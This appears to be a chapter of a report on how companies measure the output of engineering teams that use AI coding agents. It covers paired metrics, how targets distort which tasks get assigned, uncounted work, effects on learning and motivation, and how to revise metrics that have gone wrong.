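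Better AI review could remove the queue but might still miss faults, particularly if similar models write the code, the tests and the review. Lyu and colleagues describe teams where tests become the standard for judging an agent just because they exist. They also describe "comprehension debt", which builds up when code enters a system faster than developers can understand it. An AI reviewer that approves 32 changes a week saves 24 hours of reading, but it may leave nobody on the team who knows what those changes do. A manager could have people fully review a random sample of the approved changes and count the serious faults that the AI missed.

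### A check that a manager can run

A company can check whether a rise in output means more value by comparing similar teams, tracking a few paired metrics and listing who else bears the burden. Suppose one team gets a new coding agent in March and a similar team gets it in June. The manager records weekly averages for both teams over the twelve weeks before the March rollout and the twelve weeks after it.

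| Weekly average | Team with the agent, before and after | Comparison team, before and after | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 40 → 70 | 40 → 44 | +26 |
| Serious faults that reach customers | 2 → 4 | 2 → 2 | +2 |
| Customer requests resolved | 10 → 13 | 10 → 11 | +2 |
| Review hours from people outside both teams | 6 → 18 | 6 → 6 | +12 |

The last column subtracts the comparison team's change, as in the study of the medical-device company's quota. The agent seems to have added 26 merged changes a week (65%) but only two resolved requests (20%).

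The manager should count the total number of faults as well as the rate. Faults per hundred merged changes rose only from 5 to 5.7, but customers experienced twice as many faults. The manager should also count a request as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back with the same problem within, say, a month. Otherwise, a poor repair and the later fix could count as two successes.

The extra work for other people is easy to miss because it appears on other teams' calendars. Here, outside reviewers spend 12 more hours a week. If each extra fault takes support staff and operations engineers five hours, that adds another 10 hours a week. At $100 an hour, the 22 hours cost $2,200. Adding $2,000 for tokens brings the total to $4,200 a week, or $2,100 for each additional request. Before the agent, the eight engineers cost about $32,000 a week at the same hourly rate and resolved 10 requests,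 or $3,200 each. On these numbers the agent is worth having, though by a far smaller margin than one would infer from the count of merged changes.

The comparison works only if the two teams are separate enough. If the comparison team supplied the 12 extra review hours, its own output would fall and the agent would look better than it was. Letting teams volunteer can also make the agent look better than it is, because keen teams may have been improving anyway. If possible, the manager should choose by lot which team goes first. Comparing the new agent with the tools people already use is also better than forbidding AI in one team, because METR's second trial shows how people get around such a ban.

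Engineers' opinions can help explain the figures. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and preferably surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of individual engineers. If the engineers with the agent say they are three times as valuable while resolved requests rise by 20%, the manager could ask which work the request count leaves out. That work might be a redesign that won't pay off until autumn, or it might be polished dashboards that add little value.

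The number of customer requests resolved is the most useful metric in the table, but also the noisiest. If requests get resolved at random times around these averages, chance alone would typically move the estimated gain by about 2 a week, as much as the gain itself. Chance would typically move the gain in merged changes by only about 4, compared with an estimated gain of 26. So the manager can be almost certain that the agent produced more code, but can't yet tell whether it helped customers.

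Running the comparison for nearly four times as long would halve the noise, but the agent might change in that time. Lyu and colleagues found that when a provider updates its model, an agent can start to plan and behave differently even though the team has changed nothing. Comparing four pairs of teams over the same twelve weeks would give about the same precision as the longer run, and the manager could record the model version each week to see whether it changed.

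## How a metric changes which tasks engineers are given

Engineers can respond to a metric only through the tasks they have, and a manager usually decides who gets which tasks. If the company judges the manager by the team's count, the manager has a reason to assign different tasks.

Suppose a team has five tasks: add a filter to the search page, build a large feature, replace an ageing database, delete 2,000 lines of unused code, and help a newcomer. The company has just started comparing teams by the number of merged changes. The manager puts the filter first because it will merge within two days, and splits the large feature into six pieces that will count as six changes, though splitting large features is often sensible anyway. The manager assigns the pieces with a clear description and a good test to coding agents, which are fastest at that kind of work. The engineers write the prompts,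 then check and repair the results. Replacing the database, deleting the old code and helping the newcomer add little to the count, so they wait until something breaks or somebody volunteers.

A manager could defend each of these choices and might not notice their combined effect. Nobody seems to have recorded which tasks managers assigned before and after a company introduced such a count, so the sequence is an inference. The closest evidence is from sales, where managers near their own quota had a reason to keep poor performers and kept them.

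### The price of a 30-hour migration

Suppose that replacing the database means moving all the customer records to a new system. This migration takes 30 hours and counts as one merged change. A feature takes 4 hours and also counts as one merged change, so an engineer could finish 7.5 features in the same time. If the manager assigns the migration, the count of merged changes rises by 1 instead of 7.5.

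The migration may still be the better use of the time. If the old database has an even chance of failing within a year, and a failure would take 100 hours to clean up, the migration saves 50 hours on average for 30 hours of work. But the saving won't show up in this quarter's count, and the team may have a different manager by next year.

Coding agents can make the migration look even worse. At the company that aimed to double its merged pull requests, He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised developers' pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. If features speed up by 44% and the migration by 12%, a feature takes 2.8 hours and the migration 26.8. An engineer could then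 produce 9.6 counted changes by building features in the time the migration takes.

Agents may also make some migrations much faster. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs cites a claim by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the company's AI assistant helped cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours.

The company could give the migration more weight, or exempt the team from part of its target while somebody works on it.

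| Rule | Credit for 30 hours of features | Credit for the migration | What the manager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every merged change counts as 1 | 7.5 | 1 | Features |
| The migration counts as 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Neither |
| The migration counts as 10 | 7.5 | 10 | The migration |
| The target drops by 7.5 during the migration | 7.5 | 8.5 | The migration, slightly |

In the last row, the manager has 7.5 fewer changes to deliver and still gets one for the migration.

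Weights like these depend on an estimate of the hours, which usually comes from people who benefit from a high one. A team that claims the migration will take 40 hours gets a weight of 10 for 30 hours of work. It could also start labeling ordinary features as migrations. Even an honest weight becomes too high if an agent cuts the migration to 6 hours. A weight of 7.5 then gives the manager five times as much credit per hour as features do, which encourages the manager to look for more databases to move. Exemptions have a similar weakness, because an engineer can log 30 hours on the migration, finish it in 18, and use the other 12 to build three features.

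Another option is to reserve one day in five for work that doesn't count toward the metric, and base the target on the other four. The manager then gains nothing by inflating an estimate. Someone still has to check that the team doesn't use the fifth day for features. This is easy for a migration, because the old database is either still running or switched off, but much harder for mentoring.

### What people do differently once they have the tool

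AI tools can change the mix of tasks even when no one has set a target. From June 2022, GitHub gave developers who maintained highly ranked open-source projects free access to its assistant Copilot, but kept the ranking and the cut-off secret. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared developers just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise have been much alike. Over two years, free access raised coding's share of their public activity by 5.4 percentage points. It lowered the share of project management (such as handling problem reports, assigning work and reviewing other people's changes) by 10 points, or about a quarter. Developers with free access also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages.

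The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. Only about 16% of these developers used Copilot in the first year. For them to lower the average by 10 points, each would have had to cut project management by about 60 points, which is more than the typical share of around 40%. The study also predates coding agents. Copilot at that time mostly completed code as people typed.

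*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports that after Copilot's launch, the core contributors to open-source projects made fewer commits, relative to other contributors, and reviewed about 6% more pull requests. The paper puts the fall in commits at 42.9%, but its coefficient implies about 30%.

Both findings could be right. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had free access to the tool with similar people who didn't, while the other study looked at what happened to experienced people once everyone could get it. A developer with an assistant can write more code and do less reviewing, but someone still has to review the extra code, and projects tend to rely on their most experienced members for that.

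JetBrains engineers used coding agents in the summer of 2026 without a target. In a staff survey there by Agarwal and colleagues, 55% of respondents said they had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they reported spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among everyone else, although team leads reported no more benefit from AI than others did.

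The agents also helped with work that might otherwise have waited. Technical staff described something they had done in the past month only because they had an agent, and a quarter of the 44 answers were about tasks they would have put off or handed to somebody else. One was a programming problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up". Another fifth of the answers were about internal tools. JetBrains sells AI coding tools and the answers are self-reports, but they suggest that an agent can reduce the amount of neglected work if managers leave people time for it.

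People seem to change the work they control alone more easily than the work they share. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), office workers who used an AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 25%, but about as much time in meetings as before. Similarly, an engineer can decide alone to hand coding to an agent, but not to cancel a planning meeting.

### Separating the tool from the target

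It is much harder to tell what a target adds. In a study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled at the company with the doubling target. Managers increased their own pull requests by about 86% when they started using AI, more than any other group. They may have enjoyed getting back to coding, or the target may have made coding look like a good use of their time. Nobody recorded whether they spent less time helping their teams.

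The company's engineers appear to have kept doing maintenance. By April 2026, maintenance per developer had grown 1.8-fold, the same as pull requests overall, though features and bug fixes grew faster. The maintenance category covers only work that ends in a pull request, such as tests, documentation and updates to outside code, and agents do much of that well. It leaves out design and mentoring. The researchers also couldn't separate the target's effect from that of other changes across the company in June 2025.

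In 2025, Amazon engineers said some teams had shrunk from about a dozen developers to half that number but still had to deliver as much code, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Jacobs. A website feature that used to take a few weeks was often due within days. Engineers spent less time brainstorming and more time reviewing AI-generated code. Using AI was technically optional, but they said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews.

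These accounts come from a small number of engineers, and several things changed at once. An assistant that writes code gives people more to review. A shorter deadline pushes them to use the assistant for code they would rather write by hand. Halving a team doubles the work expected of each person, with or without AI.

| Setting | AI tool | Target | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, Hoffmann and colleagues | Free for some developers | None | More coding, less project management |
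| JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues | Voluntary | None | Checking colleagues' AI material, some postponed tasks done |
| Software company, He and colleagues | Adopted at different times | The same for everyone | More features, fixes and reviewing |
| Amazon, Jacobs | In wide use | Higher, with smaller teams | More reviewing, shorter deadlines |
| Medical-device company with the usage quota | The same for everyone | Lowered in some branches first | Not recorded |

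To isolate the target's effect, a researcher would have to change the target while everyone kept the same AI tools, and record which tasks managers assigned. None of these studies did that. The study of the medical-device company came closest, but its data covered queries and sales, not task assignments. A company with twenty teams using the same agent could choose ten at random, count merged changes only for those ten, and compare how long design work, maintenance and requests for help waited in each group.

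### Who does the work that doesn't count?

Suppose that an unreliable test costs each of eight engineers an hour a week. Repairing it takes 12 hours, the time needed for three features. Over the next 13 weeks, the repair saves each engineer 13 hours. The engineer who does it gains one hour overall, while the other seven gain 13 hours each, so everyone wants the test repaired but would prefer that a colleague do it.

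In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues used a laboratory experiment to study who volunteers for a task that everyone wants done but would rather leave to someone else. They put students into anonymous groups of three and gave each group two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each member got $1. If somebody did, the volunteer got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

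When Babcock and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups that were all male or all female, men and women volunteered equally often. This suggests that the difference came mainly from what people expected of each other rather than from women liking such tasks more. In another version, an outsider could ask one group member to volunteer. The outsiders asked women more often, and women were more likely to agree.

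Babcock and colleagues found a similar pattern at a large public university, which emailed 3,271 academics asking them to volunteer for faculty senate committees. Academics generally see such work as less useful for promotion than research. Women volunteered at a higher rate (7.0%) than men (2.6%). Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5% of the committee members.

Students playing for a dollar or two and academics avoiding a committee are not much like an engineering team, so the gender pattern may not carry over. On some teams, the uncounted work may instead fall to newcomers, or to the one person who understands the old system. But if the pattern does carry over, a manager who asks in the team chat whether "someone" could look at the broken test will tend to leave men with more time for counted work. If the manager then compares people by merged changes, the men will look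 more productive.

The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* recommends that managers assign such tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and give credit for them in annual reviews. To give credit, managers again have to decide how much each task should count. They can avoid this by using a rota if the tasks are of similar size, because everyone then loses about the same amount of work that the metric counts. A rota works better for fixing broken tests than for design work, which needs particular people.

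### Learning as uncounted work

A count of merged changes does not measure what engineers learn, such as how a payment system works. Jacobs reports that Amazon's tools increasingly automated tasks that junior engineers used to learn from, such as drafting memos and testing software. One engineer worried that juniors would not gain the know-how they need for promotion.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

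Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the group with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be chance. That group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. Engineers also need debugging skills to check an agent's code.

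The results differed a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
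| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

At these speeds, people who delegated everything would finish 23% more tasks in a day than people who asked about the code afterwards. A manager who counted tasks would therefore prefer full delegation, even though the people who delegated everything scored less than half as high on the quiz. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

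Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result may apply to anyone who has to learn an unfamiliar system. It is weaker evidence of how a junior engineer develops over several years.

The trial also doesn't show how a target affects learning, because Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same flat fee. The gap therefore comes from access to AI among people who were all rushing. With less time pressure, more of them might have asked for explanations. Testing that would require another pair of groups told to learn as much as possible.

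Later studies give mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 programming students twice, and those who had worked without AI remembered more both times. They had also spent nearly twice as long on the third, harder task, which might explain part of the difference.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access.

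Output is therefore a poor guide to learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one uses AI to support practice and the other to avoid practice. Their managers would see the same number of merged changes.

A manager could give a newcomer one fault a week to trace without an agent. If this takes six hours instead of the two it would take with an agent, the team loses four hours, enough time to build one feature. Over a 13-week quarter, the team's count would be 13 changes lower, and the skills the newcomer gains may mostly benefit their next team.

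## Which tasks engineers find meaningful, and what targets do to motivation

When a metric displaces design or mentoring, the firm loses that work, and the engineer may lose the part of the job they liked best. Researchers usually call work meaningful if the person doing it believes it matters. Such work isn't always enjoyable, since an engineer can find a security repair both important and dull. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, is closer to enjoyment.

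Most studies measure meaning by asking people about their jobs. A model that Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published in 1976 uses scores from 1 to 7 for five features of a job: the variety of skills it needs, whether the person completes a whole piece of work, how much the work matters to others, how free the person is to decide how to do it, and how clearly the work itself shows whether it went well. They combined the scores like this:

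motivating potential = (variety + wholeness + importance)/3 × freedom × feedback

An engineer who rates all five features 5 gets a score of 125. If a new rule about AI use lowers the rating for freedom to 3, the score falls to 75, even though the tasks are the same. Later research found that adding the ratings works about as well, so the 40% drop is not a precise estimate.

Experimenters often prefer to measure motivation by what people do, such as whether they continue a task without pay or how little pay they will accept to repeat it. Companies mostly rely on surveys. Microsoft, for example, asks employees whether they feel energised by their work and find it meaningful. Houck and colleagues report that developers who are unhappy in their jobs are twice as likely to leave within a year.

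### What engineers want to keep

In their 2024 survey at Microsoft, Kumar and colleagues asked developers how they would divide an ideal week. Developers wanted to spend about 20% of it writing new code, compared with 11% in reality, and 15% designing systems, compared with 6%. They wanted less time in meetings, on security rules and on customer support. Very satisfied developers had weeks that resembled their ideal fairly well (a typical correlation of 0.59), while very dissatisfied developers had weeks with almost no resemblance to theirs (0.10). Part of this difference may arise because someone who has just had a good week describes it as ideal.

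Kumar and colleagues suggest automating tasks such as code review and mentoring because developers who felt productive but dissatisfied spent a lot of time on them. But when Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025 for *AI Where It Matters* (2025), many wanted people to keep doing the mentoring because it builds relationships. The developers also rated how valuable each task was and how much they identified with it, meaning roughly how well it matched their interests and their idea of themselves as engineers.

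| Task | Considered it valuable | Identified with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98% | 97% |
| Learning | 84% | 94% |
| System design | 98% | 91% |
| Code review | 97% | 77% |
| Fixing bugs | 97% | 73% |
| Mentoring | 69% | 70% |
| Testing | 97% | 59% |
| Setting up environments | 86% | 42% |
| Documentation | 85% | 31% |

Most developers thought documentation was valuable, but few saw it as their kind of work. It was also the task that respondents to Kumar and colleagues' survey most often wanted to automate, mentioned in 82 of 242 written answers.

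Developers were slightly less open to AI support on tasks they identified with, yet they used AI more on those tasks. A manager therefore can't tell from a usage log which work people would like to hand over. Task names such as "coding" are also too broad to show this. One developer wanted AI to write the repetitive code "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another didn't want AI to write code at all, because "That's the part I enjoy".

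Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed written answers from 448 developers, apparently from the same survey. In 74% of the answers, developers wanted AI to do no more than produce work for them to approve. A one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly developers identified with a task lowered the odds that they would let AI make decisions without approval by about 22%, while the same increase in how demanding they found the task raised those odds by about 20%. One developer who loved coding was still ready to hand it over because "there is simply too much work to do".

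That answer suggests that targets can do harm even if nobody games them. If a company expects twice as many changes, engineers have more work and may respond by giving up the tasks they most wanted to keep. *You Shall Not Pass!* warns of this "throughput stampede", but the survey didn't ask about targets, so the warning is a reasonable guess.

Workers in other jobs have similar wishes. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. On average, workers favoured having AI automate 46% of the tasks. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was modest (−0.28). The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. If a manager fills the freed time with a higher quota, workers no longer have that reason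 to want automation.

All of these surveys are from 2025 or earlier, before agents wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. Some of the developers who identified with coding may since have found that they liked solving problems more than writing code, while others may miss writing it themselves.

### Rewards for something people already like

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave 24 students a block puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them $1 for each figure they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long the students played with the puzzle instead of reading a magazine. Between the first session and the third, when nobody was paid, the time fell by about 50 seconds in the group that had been paid and rose by about 28 seconds in the unpaid group. With 12 students in each group, this could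 have been chance, but many later experiments found the same pattern. When Deci praised students instead of paying them, their interest did not fall similarly.

Deci and his colleague Richard Ryan explained such results with self-determination theory. It holds that people stay interested in an activity when they feel they have chosen it and are good at it. Payment can make a person feel controlled, while sincere praise can make them feel competent.

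Small payments can reduce effort even while people are receiving them. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Everyone got a fixed fee, and three of the four groups also got money for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
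| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pupils collected money for charity door to door. Those paid a 1% commission collected about a third less than those paid nothing, and those paid 10% still collected slightly less than the unpaid pupils.

These results complicate the case for weak incentives. In the economic models, a small bonus does little harm because it changes behaviour only a little. But if it also makes people see a task as a poorly paid transaction, no bonus may be better. A manager can still discuss AI use with an engineer without attaching a bonus to each query.

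Psychologists have argued for decades about how common this loss of interest is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the experiments in 1994 and found little general harm from rewards. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that promised rewards such as money reduced later interest in enjoyable tasks. Unexpected rewards and rewards for dull tasks did not. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that the harm on enjoyable tasks came from promised rewards only loosely tied to how well people did.

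By either account, a bonus for using many tokens looks like a bad idea for engineers who enjoy experimenting with AI, because the bonus is promised in advance and has little to do with how well they work. The two sides would disagree more about a bonus for solving a hard problem well. However, most of the experiments lasted an hour or less and measured interest after the reward had stopped, whereas an engineer's metric may stay in place for years. Interest in a career is also probably harder to weaken than interest in a puzzle.

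### Minimums and monitoring

A required minimum can also discourage people. In Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player chose how many points to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could first impose a minimum. When the recipient could require at least 5 points, players gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if the minimum was imposed. Several replications by other researchers also found that control made people less generous, but usually by too little to make the minimum harmful overall.

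Something similar may have happened at the medical-device company. When some branches halved their quota, even employees who had never come close to the old one sent more useful queries. The old quota can't have been holding them back directly, but it may have put them off using the tool. Alternatively, the managers who passed on the news may have drawn attention to the tool.

Evidence on monitoring alone points the same way but is weaker. A 2022 review by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of people under electronic monitoring and found slightly more stress and no improvement in performance. The effect probably depends a lot on what the employer does with the data, which engineers often have to guess.

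### What happens when the work is visibly pointless

In *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid 40 students to build small Lego figures. The students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, and they could stop whenever they liked. For half of them, the experimenter put the finished figures on the desk, and for the others, took each figure apart while the student was building the next one.

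Students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, while those who watched theirs being destroyed built 7.2, about a third fewer. After seven figures the next one paid $1.23, and after ten it paid $0.90. By this rough measure, students who had to watch somebody destroy their last figure wanted over a third more money to build another.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to office work, students searched sheets of paper for pairs of letters, again for falling pay. They completed about nine sheets when the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. When the experimenter put each sheet on a pile without looking, they completed 6.8, nearly as few as the 6.3 they completed when the experimenter shredded each one unread.

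An engineer who asks an agent for a prototype and deletes it unread is in a similar position, but the students could stop, while an engineer with a quota has to continue until the number is high enough. People who can't do less work may do it worse instead. In an online experiment by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner with around 2,500 workers, those who learned that nobody would keep their work did about as much as the others, but less accurately. At the medical-device company, people met the quota with repeated and off-task questions.

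Pointless prompting also takes an engineer much less effort than building a Lego figure, since the agent does most of the work. Ten wasted minutes a week probably won't ruin anyone's motivation. Learning that the company counts those ten minutes but not an afternoon spent helping a colleague may hurt it more. The Lego experiment can't test this, because it measured only how much of the pointless task people did, not how they worked on something useful afterwards.

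A task can also be useless to the company without feeling pointless to the person doing it. The Amazon employee who automated meaningless prompts called it the most fun they'd had at work. They had picked the problem and solved it in their own way, and they could watch the score go up, none of which is true for an engineer who types filler on the last day of the month.

### Motivation after working with AI

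Using AI may affect motivation even without a target. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did office tasks, such as writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. When the people who had used AI switched to working alone, they reported on average 11% less intrinsic motivation and 20% more boredom. Motivation and boredom changed little among those who worked alone on both tasks.

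According to Fortune (2025), the researchers think AI made people feel disconnected from the task because they weren't fully in charge of the result. But people reported feeling more in control once they were working alone again, and they were still more bored. A simpler explanation is that writing from scratch is tedious for someone who has just watched ChatGPT do it in seconds. If so, engineers may get used to the contrast. The experiments covered two short tasks, so they can't show whether the boredom lasts.

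AI can also reduce the reward for extra effort. Chen, Gong and colleagues, in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, describe an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators improve quickly at first but made further work on a picture bring much smaller gains. An engineer whose agent produces a decent design in five minutes may likewise see little point in working two days on a better one, particularly if the metric counts either one as a single change.

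Other studies have found more favourable results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because people find the work more meaningful. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites research in which programming students became more motivated with support from a language model. The link with engagement may exist because engaged employees are readier to work with AI, and the findings about students may not apply to employees. Still, these results make it hard to argue that AI generally makes work less motivating.

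How people share the work with AI may explain some of the disagreement. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a short story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. They randomly assigned the students to one of three methods:

- AI produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student only accepted or rejected them.
- The student came up with the idea and outline, and AI did the rest.
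- The student and AI worked together throughout.

All three methods took about the same time, so keeping people involved did not slow the work, at least for a 1,000-word story and a fairly old model. Students who could only accept or reject were less satisfied than the others. Their stories also scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than those of students who worked with AI throughout, after adjusting for how well each student had written alone. An engineer who only approves an agent's changes all day is in much the same position as the students who could only accept or reject, though most jobs are less strict than the study, which barred those students from contributing any ideas.

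### Who chooses what to delegate

Many engineers like working with agents, and their reasons go beyond speed. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% work that had been out of reach, and 12% new kinds of work, such as directing agents. One spent an hour automating tedious updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand and that nobody would otherwise have done. Another wrote that "AI gives me a virtual team to go explore all the ideas I have".

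The question encouraged positive answers because it didn't ask what people had lost. The paper also warns that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge and stop finding meaning in it. The researchers based this warning on their own interpretation and earlier literature, and didn't count how many developers were in this position. Houck and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of developers who regularly used AI said it made them more satisfied with their jobs.

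In most of these favourable accounts, the developers seem to have decided for themselves what to use AI for. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes interviews with 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT company. People who were required to use AI felt it had stripped their work of meaning. At the law firm, paralegals who had been asked which tasks bored them began using the AI tool for legal research and case analysis, and lobbied to join strategy meetings. Paralegals whose manager had promised faster drafting described themselves as cogs in a machine.

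*Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested choice more directly, in an experiment where 274 people supervised simulated drones through ten critical situations. An AI system limited them to one, two, four or all six possible actions. With only one action, they performed better, because the AI's recommendation was always right. But they also felt less free and found the work less meaningful, and these feelings got stronger as the session went on. A company that measured only performance would have chosen the one-action version, even though people found it the least meaningful.

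Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some engineers choose which tasks to give an agent and others follow a rule, though it would be fairly easy to do. Without that evidence, the most plausible reading is that AI helps motivation when it takes over work the engineer wanted to give up, and hurts it when a manager or a quota determines what the engineer gives up. Engineers can't always choose, though, because somebody has to check the agents' code even if nobody on the team wants to.

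### Finding out without creating another target

A manager can learn most of this by asking each engineer how they spent the last month, how they would have liked to spend it, and which tasks they would keep even if an agent did them equally well. One engineer's answers might look like this:

| Task | Last month | Ideal month | Keep it if an agent were as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code by hand | 5% | 20% | Yes, the difficult parts |
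| Designing systems | 10% | 25% | Yes |
| Checking agents' changes | 45% | 20% | Only for the payment system |
| Helping colleagues | 10% | 15% | Yes |
| Set-up and security forms | 30% | 20% | No |

This engineer would like to move 35% of the month to other tasks. The manager probably can't grant all of that, but might find a colleague who likes checking code and dislikes design, or let an agent fill in most of the forms. If the gap was only 15% before the company set a target for merged changes, the target may have contributed to the increase, though new tools or a difficult project could also explain it.

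The manager then has to change some assignments, because engineers who describe their ideal month and get the same work afterwards won't bother answering next time. The manager also needs to ask again about twice a year, because an engineer who insisted on writing every line of code in 2024 may now be happy to let an agent do it.

The gap would make a poor target. If the company told managers to bring it below 20%, the easiest way would be to persuade engineers to want less. If this engineer settles for an "ideal" month with 10% coding, 15% design, 40% checking, 10% helping and 25% forms, the gap falls to 10% even though the actual month is unchanged. Engineers would also be less honest if they thought disliking code review could count against them, so the conversation should be separate from the annual review. An anonymous survey is safer for comparing whole departments, and a manager whose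 department scores badly should have to look into it rather than lose a bonus.

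## Changing or withdrawing a metric that has gone wrong

A company often learns from a large bill or a complaint that a metric has gone wrong, but neither shows what to change. If engineers leave agents running to reach a monthly minimum, the minimum may be too high, too much may depend on meeting it, or tokens may be the wrong thing to count. A manager has six main options, and companies often combine them.

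| Change | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Quick, and reduces filler | People still aim for the number |
| Stop rewarding the metric but keep watching it | The firm keeps the information | Engineers may not believe that nothing depends on it |
| Move to team or outcome metrics | Closer to what the firm wants | Results come late and belong to several people |
| Review the highest and lowest users in person | A person can tell good reasons from bad ones | Takes time, and can feel like an accusation |
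| Cap spending | Limits the bill at once | Blocks worthwhile use along with waste |
| Drop the metric | Nobody has a reason to game it any more | Managers may turn to something worse |

Lowering the target makes sense when the firm wants some of what the metric counts but has asked for too much. This seems to have been the case at the medical-device company, where halving the query quota mostly removed filler queries. A lower quota helps less when an engineer has no use for the tool, because they still have to invent something to ask.

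Employees may not believe an announcement that a number no longer affects reviews. Amazon's employees doubted a similar promise about token statistics. A manager can make the promise more believable by deleting the individual figures and keeping only team totals. But the manager then can't see who needs help with the tool, and has to ask.

Dropping the metric is the simplest option once it has served its purpose. But managers still have to decide whom to promote, and without better evidence they may just replace it with another number from the logs.

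### How measures wear out

*Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems* (2003), by the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, examines how an employer revises its measures. It looks at the Job Training Partnership Act, under which the American government funded local agencies to train poor people for work. Agencies earned extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs on the day they officially left the programme. But the agencies could choose that day, within limits. They could record a trainee's exit on the day the person found a job, and keep an unemployed trainee enrolled in case they found one later.

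In a 2004 paper, Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed these exits to improve their figures, which made the training less effective. Over the years the government limited how long agencies could keep idle trainees enrolled, and began to check whether people had jobs about three months after they left. It also dropped a measure of cost, which had favoured cheap, short courses.

Courty and Marschke argue that an employer can't foresee every way people will game a measure, so it introduces one, learns from experience how people game it, and then repairs or replaces it. On this view, some gaming is to be expected even with well-designed measures. A new measure will also tend to look better in its first months than later, because people haven't yet learned how to game it.

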